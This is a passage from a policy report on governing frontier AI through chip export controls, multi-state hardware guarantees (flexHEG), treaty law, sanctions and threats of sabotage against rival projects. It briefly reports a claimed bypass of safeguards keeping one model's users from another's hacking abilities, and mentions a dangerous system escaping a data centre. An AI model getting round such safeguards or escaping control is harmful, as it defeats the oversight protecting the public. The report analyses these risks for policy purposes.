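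Inspections can find what software misses. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing chips may be in a warehouse and not in China, but a gap of 50,000 is a good reason to ask where they are. Scher and colleagues would go much further, giving inspectors continuous physical access to monitored data centres until engineers develop reliable controls inside the chips.

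### The leverage of supplier states

Supply controls don't require a new institution, but somebody still has to decide who gets chips. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how governments use this kind of position. Networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and officials able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the article's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange payments. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

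Chip controls could produce both effects. Fleet Intelligence sends data on customers' machines to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and American officials can use the software in audits. Licences let Washington cut a buyer off, and it can also change the terms after the sale. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that a foreign data centre that starts renting enough capacity to Chinese companies now needs American authorisation for chips it already owns. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had earlier backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to do this.

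The terms also change with American politics. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system, and in November 2026 it formally cancelled most of it and imposed licence requirements on five named countries instead. Data centre owners in Brazil, which had no vote on any of these policies, have had to plan for all three.

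The most drastic use of export controls in 2026 involved models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had no choice but to switch both models off for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

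Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Officials had told the company that somebody had found a way past the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one specific case and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

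The government may have been right about the danger, but outsiders couldn't check. Some observers saw the order as punishment, because Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the motive was punishment or an extreme concern for security. Either way, a hospital in Nairobi that depended on the model would have lost it overnight and had nowhere to appeal.

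Supply controls formally avoid a world government, but they give one national government part of a world government's power without the votes, term limits or published budget that a treaty body would have. They are still less dangerous than a world government in that the United States can deny chips to France but can't tax the French, and France can look for another supplier.

### Giving several states the switch

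Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose to take the switch away from any single state. Their design, known as flexHEG, would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor, the guarantee processor, which can read all the data going in and out.
2. The guarantee processor signs statements with a secret key. It can certify that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.
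3. If somebody opens the case, a separate mechanism wipes the key. It can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
4. Optionally, the guarantee processor enforces rules, such as refusing to continue a training run above the limit.
5. Every three months or so it must install an update, or it stops the chip from working. An update that changes the rules needs the signatures of several states.

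Requiring signatures from several states is safer than giving one government sole control. If n states hold keys and an update needs k signatures, any k states together can impose a bad rule, and any n − k + 1 can block a good one. With five states and four required signatures, four could impose a rule and two could block it.

If chips stop when an update fails to arrive, however, two of the five states could shut down every chip in the world by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would give each state that power. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore suggest a baseline set of rules for chips to fall back on, which would also serve as a bill of rights for users. This seems essential. If the baseline contained the worldwide training limit and guaranteed ordinary uses, the limit would stay in force and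 hospitals could keep using their chips during a dispute between the states.

States also have to believe that the device does what its designers claim. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened at least one American encryption standard. For two blocs that distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie propose putting two guarantee processors in each chip, one from each bloc, and having the chip lock if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. Other countries could trust the result as long as the blocs did not collude, so the design would do little to reassure anyone who fears that the United States and China might one day agree to run the world together.

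Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one of n sabotaged chips would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for a thousand chips and 95% for three thousand. That would probably catch someone trying to train a large model in secret, but a thief who needed only one sabotaged chip to copy a finished model would go undetected 99.9% of the time.

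Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. Chipmakers already sell "confidential computing", which encrypts data inside the chip and can certify some of the chip's settings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares ways to get from there to the full design, ranging from software changes to custom hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the strongest security to take several years. They also note that a chip can't detect its user's intentions, such as whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it.

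They concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could be abused, but argue that a system that only verified claims would give states no new power to coerce. That holds only if the hardware can do nothing except verify. A processor that stops the chip unless it accepts regular updates already provides a means of coercion, and key holders could use one signed update to turn a verification system into a system of control. A verification-only device should therefore have no physical means of stopping the chip.

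States that can make chips could also leave the agreement by producing chips without the device. Petrie and colleagues see this as a limit on the agreement, but it also protects against permanent rule, though only for the few states with chip factories. A country that buys all its chips abroad could leave the agreement and still have chips in its data centres that enforce foreign rules.

The agreement lasts only if the chipmaking states choose to stay in it. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, it is stable under three conditions. Members must catch cheating early enough that a cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 10% or more, and value winning at less than 1.5 times the shared balance of power. A rough check gives the same boundary. If the agreement is worth 1 and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, cheating at these limits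 is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying. If a government values victory at twice the balance, cheating is worth 1.35 and the agreement fails. Leaders who expect superintelligence to settle the contest between the great powers for good may well value victory that highly.

### What weakens the control

Smuggling is already a large leak in chip controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure blends two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press reports of chips that disappeared on the way, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that investigators detect roughly a quarter of the trade. Its median is about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers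 by their likely sales, and its median is about 700,000. The similarity of the two medians is reassuring, although both rest partly on guesses.

Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's stock, enough for more than 800 clusters that could each finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a month. A system that controls 97% of chips can therefore constrain the largest projects well but enforce a strict worldwide ban poorly. The 3% figure probably overstates how much smuggling there would be under a treaty, because dealers in China can now sell these chips openly without breaking Chinese law. If Beijing joined the ban, it would have reason to arrest them.

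Chinese chipmaking is the second weakness. China can't buy EUV machines, so its factories use older equipment, with lower output and more faulty chips. Huawei also got some of its supply from factories that the controls were meant to stop it from using. CSIS cites allegations that it obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Each new restriction also gives Beijing another reason to fund this work. That is the best argument for Huang's former position that Nvidia should keep selling to China, though Chinese leaders wanted independence from American chips long before 2022.

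Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Large companies already train single models across several data centres, and volunteers have trained much smaller ones over the ordinary internet. This adds communication time, but it hides the buildings and power use that satellites could otherwise detect. A register of chips would still work, because the run needs just as many chips in total.

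Better algorithms do reduce that total, and no export licence can stop them.

### How long the chokepoint may last

The control fails when a secret project can get enough hidden chips to train a dangerous system. If the project needs C chips today and can hide S of them, and g is again the yearly gain from better algorithms, that takes

t = ln(C/S) / ln g

years. Nobody knows what C is. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, ten times the threshold in California's law. A 30-day run would then need about 770,000 H100-equivalents.

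| Hidden H100-equivalents | Threefold progress a year | 1.8-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 years | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 7 years |
| 100,000 | 2 years | 3.5 years |

Training for a year instead of a month takes a twelfth as many chips, which shortens the times in the first column by more than two years and those in the second by more than four. With year-long training, someone with 100,000 hidden chips could start training now.

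A single smuggling ring can now move more than 100,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips. Epoch AI counts about 111,000 in the allegations against Megaspeed and 141,000 in a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Good location checks and inspections might reduce the number of hidden H100-equivalents to 10,000, and Chinese cooperation perhaps to 1,000.

Chinese factories could also shorten the useful life of chip controls. If they make EUV chips by 2030 and need a few more years to reach large volumes, then in the early 2030s suppliers outside China would lose most of their power to deny it chips. They would keep that power much longer over countries such as Iran or Brazil, unless China sold chips to them. Together, the two estimates suggest that chip controls will stay useful for another two to eight years, with the lower end more likely without China's participation. If China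 joined, inspectors would cover its factories too, and only better algorithms and hidden chip stocks would limit how long the controls stayed useful.

The short life of chip controls has the advantage of making them a poor basis for permanent rule. But those who enforce the controls will expect them to weaken, and are likely to ask for wider powers before they stop working.

### Who could abuse each arrangement

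The three ways to organise the control differ mainly in how many governments it takes to misuse it.

| | One supplier state | Suppliers' club | Shared keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | The United States | The US, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | The states that hold keys |
| Who can cut off a buyer unfairly | One government | Any member with an irreplaceable stage | Enough key holders to sign a rule |
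| Effect on chips already sold | Loss of repairs and new supplies | Loss of repairs and new supplies | The chips may stop |
| How a victim escapes | Other suppliers, or its own factories | Its own factories | Its own factories, after replacing its chips |
| Ready in 2026 | Yes | Partly | No |

A club is safer than one state when the decision is whether to supply a buyer, because its members have to agree. But any one member can deny chips, because making them requires every stage of production. If the Netherlands stops selling machines, nobody can build a new factory for the most advanced chips, even if Taiwan objects. Without further rules, a club therefore gives several states the power to cut off supply instead of one. Its members are also unequal. The Match Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes it, would let the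 strongest member compel the others, which would bring the club close to a single supplier state.

Shared keys need the most governments to agree before anyone can misuse them, but the misuse would be the hardest to escape. A country that loses its chip supplier can keep using its chips for several years while it looks for another supplier. If the key holders turned against it, its chips could stop working the same day. I would not put enforcement keys in chips until a smaller system that can only verify claims has run for some years and outsiders have tried to break it.

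For the years before that, a suppliers' club could protect its customers by promising to sell to any country that accepts the training limit, whatever its other policies. Nuclear fuel offers a precedent. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that lose their supply for political reasons. A state must satisfy the agency's inspectors to use the reserve, but its foreign policy doesn't matter. A reserve of computing capacity on similar terms would give a small state another source if the United States suddenly stopped supplying it.

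## Dealing with states that never join

A suppliers' club that sells chips to every country that accepts the training limit still has to decide what to do about a country that refuses. It cannot simply apply the limit there, because under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. Article 35 requires that consent to be in writing if the treaty imposes an obligation.

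The rule also protects countries that never joined the Vienna Convention, because it is customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and regard as binding. One such country is France, which cast the only vote against the Convention. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice refused to hold West Germany to the method of drawing sea boundaries in a treaty that the country had signed but never ratified.

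A treaty rule can become customary international law and then bind states that never joined, but a state that objects from the start can usually remain exempt. A government that rejected an AI treaty would presumably object openly from the start.

### What members can do without the outsider's consent

Members can't make law for an outsider, but they can choose how to deal with it. They have three lawful ways to put pressure on it:

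- They can set conditions on trade. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it sees fit, unless it has promised otherwise.
- They can set conditions on entry to their ports and markets, which they control.
- They can ask the UN Security Council for measures that bind every UN member. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto these.

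Most governments belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules limit trade restrictions but allow some conditions on imports. In 1998 its judges examined an American ban on shrimp from countries whose boats did not protect sea turtles. They accepted the ban's aim, but objected that the United States made other countries copy its programme and treated some better than others. The United States then began to accept any programme that worked about as well, and the ban survived a second challenge in 2001.

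Members of an AI treaty should likewise accept any national system that keeps training below the limit. Governments already want that freedom. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris Call meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Force is not on the list. The UN Charter allows a state to use it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

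### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful example of pressure through trade. Its members had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main gases that damage the ozone layer, from non-members in 1990, and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits anyway.

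*Environment and Statecraft* (2003), by the economist Scott Barrett, explains why the trade ban worked. Without it, a country could stay out, benefit from the repaired ozone layer and attract the factories that members were closing. The ban made joining more attractive as more countries joined.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose there are 101 similar countries, each trading partner is worth 1 to a country, and staying outside saves it s. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins keeps k partners, while one that stays out keeps 100 − k partners and saves s. Joining is better when

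k > 50 + s/2.

If s is 20, every remaining country wants to join once more than 60 have joined. If s is 120, the condition requires more than 110 members, so no country ever joins for the sake of trade. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it wealth and military dominance would have a very large s.

From 1990, members also paid into a fund that covered the extra costs of developing countries, which had ten more years to comply. China and India joined soon afterwards. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty, so members rarely had to carry out the threat.

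The United States, however, had an unusually strong reason to act. According to American government estimates that Barrett cites, cutting CFCs unilaterally would have brought the country benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. A country that halted AI development unilaterally might gain only a six-month delay.

The members had also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board shows no trace of how the factory cleaned it. The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues has the same weakness, since nobody at a border can tell whether an engineer used a forbidden AI system to design a car. A ban on AI chips or on access to AI models would be much easier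 to enforce.

### Nuclear suppliers and the states that stayed out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires international inspection when its members sell nuclear material or equipment to a country it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally sold reactors and fuel only to buyers that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection.

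Four UN members have never joined the NPT: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. Of these, only South Sudan has no nuclear weapons. Israel got its reactor from France before the treaty existed. For Pakistan, the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company where he had worked. Both countries therefore had sources that later controls could not close off.

Denying supplies still has some effect. These countries stayed out largely to keep the option of building weapons, so they were always the hardest cases. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Security guarantees from the United States and the Soviet Union explain part of the difference, since they gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own bomb.

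The suppliers' commitment to the policy also weakened. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner and customer, persuaded the group to exempt India. India could then import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons. Other outsiders may expect the same treatment if they wait long enough and become useful to members.

The NPT counts as a fair success even though nine states have nuclear weapons. But Scher and colleagues hold that one superintelligence built outside an AI agreement would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, controls that only reduce the number of outsiders who build one have failed.

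### Security Council Resolution 1540 and searches at sea

The Security Council can bind countries that would never sign a treaty. On 28 April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and exports involved. The resolution also binds India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

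The Council acted after the discovery that Khan had been selling centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. More than 180 states have since reported on their laws, but checking cargo is harder than passing a law, and many poorer states lack the staff for the checks. Several governments also objected that fifteen Council members were legislating for the whole world.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every state to stop companies and individuals from training above the limit. That would cover the subsidiary in this report's first invented story, whose host state had never signed anything, and it would be the quickest way to deal with small havens. But a close copy would not cover governments' own projects, because Resolution 1540 is aimed at private groups. The United States, which opposes worldwide AI rules, can also veto any Security Council resolution.

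Governments that want to stop a shipment also need a right to search the ship. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a vessel carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it go because no law forbade the delivery. The next year the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which more than 100 countries now cooperate on searches. China and India have stayed out. The United States also made agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many ships are registered, so that it can ask to board a ship and expect a reply within hours. In October 2003 a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. Its owner agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials removed the parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, after long secret talks.

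Searches would work less well for AI chips. A 10²⁴ FLOP training run that lasts a month needs 770 H100s, which fit in about 96 servers. Those servers weigh about 12 tonnes and could travel in one shipping container. If a developer rented chips abroad instead, there would be no shipment to search.

### Inspecting ships under flags of convenience

A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with weak rules, known as a flag of convenience, and on the high seas only that country normally has authority over it. But the ship has to enter other countries' ports to unload. After the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, European maritime authorities agreed, in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, to check foreign ships in their ports against the main international safety and pollution conventions, even if the country of registration never ratified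 them. They can hold a ship until its owner repairs it and can refuse entry to ships that repeatedly violate the conventions.

They now carry out about 17,000 inspections a year and detain roughly one ship in 25. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) found that inspections by the Swedish authorities reduced the number of faults at a ship's next inspection by 63%. Competition for shipowners also began to raise standards rather than lower them, because ships under a flag with a poor record face more inspections and delays.

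The system affects only ships that need those ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers in India and China, and many have no reason to dock in Western Europe.

Governments could inspect AI models in the same way before letting companies sell them, wherever the developer trained them. An inspector can see a crack in a ship's hull but can't tell from a finished model how much computing power went into training it, so the seller would have to hand over its training records. A bigger gap is that a dangerous system could reach other countries without inspection if it escapes from a data centre in a country outside the agreement or if its developer publishes it for free.

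### Denial, sanctions and disruption in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines most of these tools and adds a last resort:

1. Members refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties, and act against smuggling. The aim is that only members own or operate hardware that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised it.
2. If a state is found to be working towards superintelligence anyway, members use diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions.
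3. If those fail, members can "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means.

Its legal form is consistent with Article 34 because the duties fall on members. They promise to deny chips to outsiders and to help, or at least not hinder, other members' "reasonable measures" against development in non-party states. But that promise can't make the measures lawful against the outsider. A cyberattack that destroys a data centre would still need a justification under the UN Charter.

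The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. Members can accept that presumption for themselves, but outsiders never agreed to it. A non-member government that ran a 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP project for weather forecasting could become a target because of this presumption.

Scher and colleagues expect these steps to be needed rarely. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That is plausible, because such a coalition would include most of the chip supply and the two largest economies. They are less confident that others could react in time if a state broke away and tried to build a superintelligence, because the draft lets countries keep their existing chips. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen the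 time needed to build one to a decade or more, but would mean giving up far more.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on threats between rivals instead of a treaty. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by spying and covertly interfering with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

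The three think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because a state that expects its rival to gain total dominance has strong reason to act first. They want governments to make the threat safer by telling each other which steps they would take and by building data centres far from cities. This approach requires no consent from outsiders and no new authority that might become permanent.

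But a threat deters only if each side can see what the other is doing and knows which act will trigger the response. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that governments could meet these conditions. Progress in AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which seismographs around the world can detect. A government unsure of its rival's progress may attack too early or learn of that progress too late.

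### What happened after strikes on nuclear sites

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and international inspectors were visiting the site. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. The programme ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors dismantled what they found.

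Israel's strike on Syria's reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 worked better. Syria, also an NPT member, had built the reactor in secret with North Korean help. It was a single building that Syria could not easily replace, and Israel found it before it started operating. Syria then bulldozed the site to hide what had stood there, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor.

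Iran has been an NPT member since 1970. Inspectors regularly visited its declared enrichment plants, although it had cut back their access and had failed to explain traces of uranium at other places. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and on 22 June American bombers hit the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In a leaked early assessment, US military intelligence estimated that the delay to Iran's programme was a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years.

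Before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and by November 2025 inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was. The United States and Israel began a much larger campaign on 28 February 2026, again partly to prevent an Iranian bomb. In March the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that almost half of the uranium had been in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there. The bombing wrecked buildings and centrifuges, but it also deprived the outside world of its best source of information.

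All three targets had joined the treaty, and none had nuclear weapons. Nobody bombed India, Israel or Pakistan to stop them from building theirs. Governments have used force against countries weak enough to attack, regardless of treaty membership, and that record gives little reason to think the threat of force would deter China or the United States. It also gives small states a reason to doubt that joining an AI agreement would protect them.

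Data centres are easier to hit than a plant inside a mountain. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. A strike on a 77,000-chip site during training could destroy $2.4 billion worth of chips and the unfinished run. But a finished model, like Iran's uranium, can be moved before a strike, since a copy fits on a hard drive. Attackers would therefore have to act before training ended, which might mean within a month. They would also have to find the right site, and from the air a data centre training a forbidden model looks like one serving hospitals. Sabotage could delay a large project that spies had identified, but would probably miss a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

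### When the leading AI powers stay outside

The MIRI draft assumes that the United States and China lead the coalition. Neither has accepted a binding limit, so the group most likely to agree on one might be European countries, Canada and some others. They would be trying to pressure the countries they depend on.

President Macron has called Europe's reliance on Nvidia's processors "very, very high", according to Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*. He also said it was very hard to make progress without Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) reports. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the United States and China had restricted access to the most advanced technology over the past year, according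 to HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*.

Europe has one strong source of leverage, ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries and repairs, American chip supplies would eventually suffer. But ASML depends on American parts, and Europe relies on the American military for much of its defence. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, the other main suppliers, rely on American forces even more. It is hard to imagine any of these governments cutting off the United States to enforce an AI treaty.

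Macron's proposal, which dpa-AFX reported from the Bridgetown summit, uses access to customers as leverage instead, by tying market access to the Paris Call. France can't do this alone, because the EU sets most rules for its common market, but Macron has said that France will promote a European regulation and try to extend the commitments to the United States and others (ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA* (2026)). The EU already has much of the legal authority this would need, since its AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

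The proposal's weak point is the standard companies would have to accept. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to "establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models, which they have yet to write. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Call sets no shared limits on risk and that the French Center for AI Safety says it lacks teeth. If companies only had to endorse principles, Google and Meta, which have not signed, could comply by signing, without changing what they do.

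A stricter condition would cost companies more, and some might leave. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it in Europe. It would pay $500 million for independent tests to keep its European customers, but it wouldn't accept a training limit that it expects to cost $25 billion a year. Even if Japan, Canada and Britain joined and doubled the revenue at stake to $20 billion, the company would still lose less by leaving. Market access could therefore get American companies to accept tests and incident reports, but probably not a halt.

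Washington might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. But Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris talks, so American officials are at least willing to discuss the subject.

The condition might also expand beyond catastrophic risk. ABC Color reports that Macron wants bans on AI uses that endanger children, but each country can already impose such bans itself. If the EU added them to the condition, outsiders would have to accept European social policy to satisfy a safety rule, and they could fairly object.

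### Joining in substance, and joining together

A government that dislikes treaties may still obey a limit. The United States never ratified the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but it stopped test explosions in 1992 and kept to that for more than three decades. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that met its limits would suit such governments. Washington and Beijing could each pass a national limit on AI training and let the other check it, and treaty members could then treat both as members. A national limit is easier to abandon than a treaty, but it doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

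Members can also protect themselves from halting alone. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven states, with at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing power. By the Epoch estimates quoted earlier, the United States has about 70% of the world total and China about 15%, so a threshold of 90% would keep the limit from taking effect until both had joined. That would remove the fear of being left behind, but it would also give each of them a veto, and smaller havens could keep operating in the meantime. The chip register and inspections could start earlier, since they do not require anyone to stop.

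### Checking whether pressure will work

Before members impose a penalty on an outsider, they should ask:

1. Does the outsider depend on something that members control, and can't it buy that elsewhere?
2. Can members see the forbidden activity in time to act?
3. Is the penalty cheap enough for members to keep up for years?

The table applies these questions to the cases above and to two possible AI cases. The results in the last two rows are predictions.

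| Outsider | Dependent? | Visible? | Cheap for members? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC producers | Yes | Mostly | Yes | All joined |
| India, Israel and Pakistan (nuclear) | Partly | Often too late | Not for long | All built weapons |
| Owners of unsafe ships | If they need the ports | Yes | Yes | Ships improved, but some go elsewhere |
| A small country hosting AI developers | Yes, for chips | Large projects only | Yes | Large projects stop, small ones may not |
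| The United States or China | Partly | Partly | No | Pressure alone fails |

Penalties work best against the small host, and long-used financial blacklists could add to the pressure on it. The difficulty is seeing what it hosts, so members would gain more from tracking chips than from harsher sanctions. Sanctions that block medicine or ordinary banking would punish people who have no say in their government's AI policy, and members would lose the support they need to keep going. Cutting off chips is better targeted, provided members restore supplies as soon as inspectors confirm that the host obeys the limit, even if it never signs.

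## What pressure on tax and money-laundering havens achieved

Rich countries have spent more than 25 years trying to change the laws of places that profit from lax rules. Tax havens let foreigners pay very little tax or hide money from their own tax office, and money-laundering havens let criminals disguise where their money came from. Both are permissive hosts for money rather than for AI developers. Most havens never agreed to the standards that others applied to them, so the campaigns against them are the longest test of what outside pressure can do.

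### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The G7, a group of large rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Its recommendations are not legally binding. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022) reports that it had 39 members and a staff of 65 in Paris. Nine regional bodies extend the standards to more than 200 economies, most of which had no part in writing them.

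The process has four steps:

1. FATF publishes standards. Among other things, governments must make it a crime to finance terrorism, and must make banks check who their customers are.
2. About every ten years, experts from other countries review a country's laws and how well they work in practice.
3. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF puts it on a public list and agrees an action plan with it.
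4. When the country has completed the plan, a team visits to check, and FATF can then remove it from the list.

In June 2000, FATF published its first list of "non-cooperative countries and territories". It had 15 entries, including the Bahamas, Nauru, Israel and Russia, and FATF added eight more in 2001. Several of them objected that a club of rich countries was judging them by rules they had never accepted. Most changed their laws anyway, and FATF removed the last country, Myanmar, in 2006.

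The present system dates from 2010 and has two lists. The grey list is for countries with weak controls that are working on an action plan, and the black list is for those with the most serious problems. On 30 October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Removing those four from the June list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the black list, but FATF asks its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

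Côte d'Ivoire, for example, took two years to get off FATF's grey list, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). After FATF listed it in October 2024, the government strengthened its supervision of banks, gave investigators better access to information on who owns companies, and prosecuted more cases.

Grey-listing carries no official penalty, and FATF does not tell banks to avoid grey-listed countries. But banks are wary of these countries because their own regulators fine them for handling dirty money. Standard Chartered, a British bank, had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. To avoid such a fine, a bank in New York will check payments from a grey-listed country more closely, charge more for them, or stop serving banks there. The country's banks then press their government to pass the laws that FATF wants.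 The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement".

### Laws changed faster than practice

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse compared how quickly countries listed by FATF and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. Almost all listed countries had a strong law five years after listing, but only about 25% of unlisted countries had adopted one over a comparable period. Germany and Brazil, which were unlisted, were slower than many poorer listed countries.

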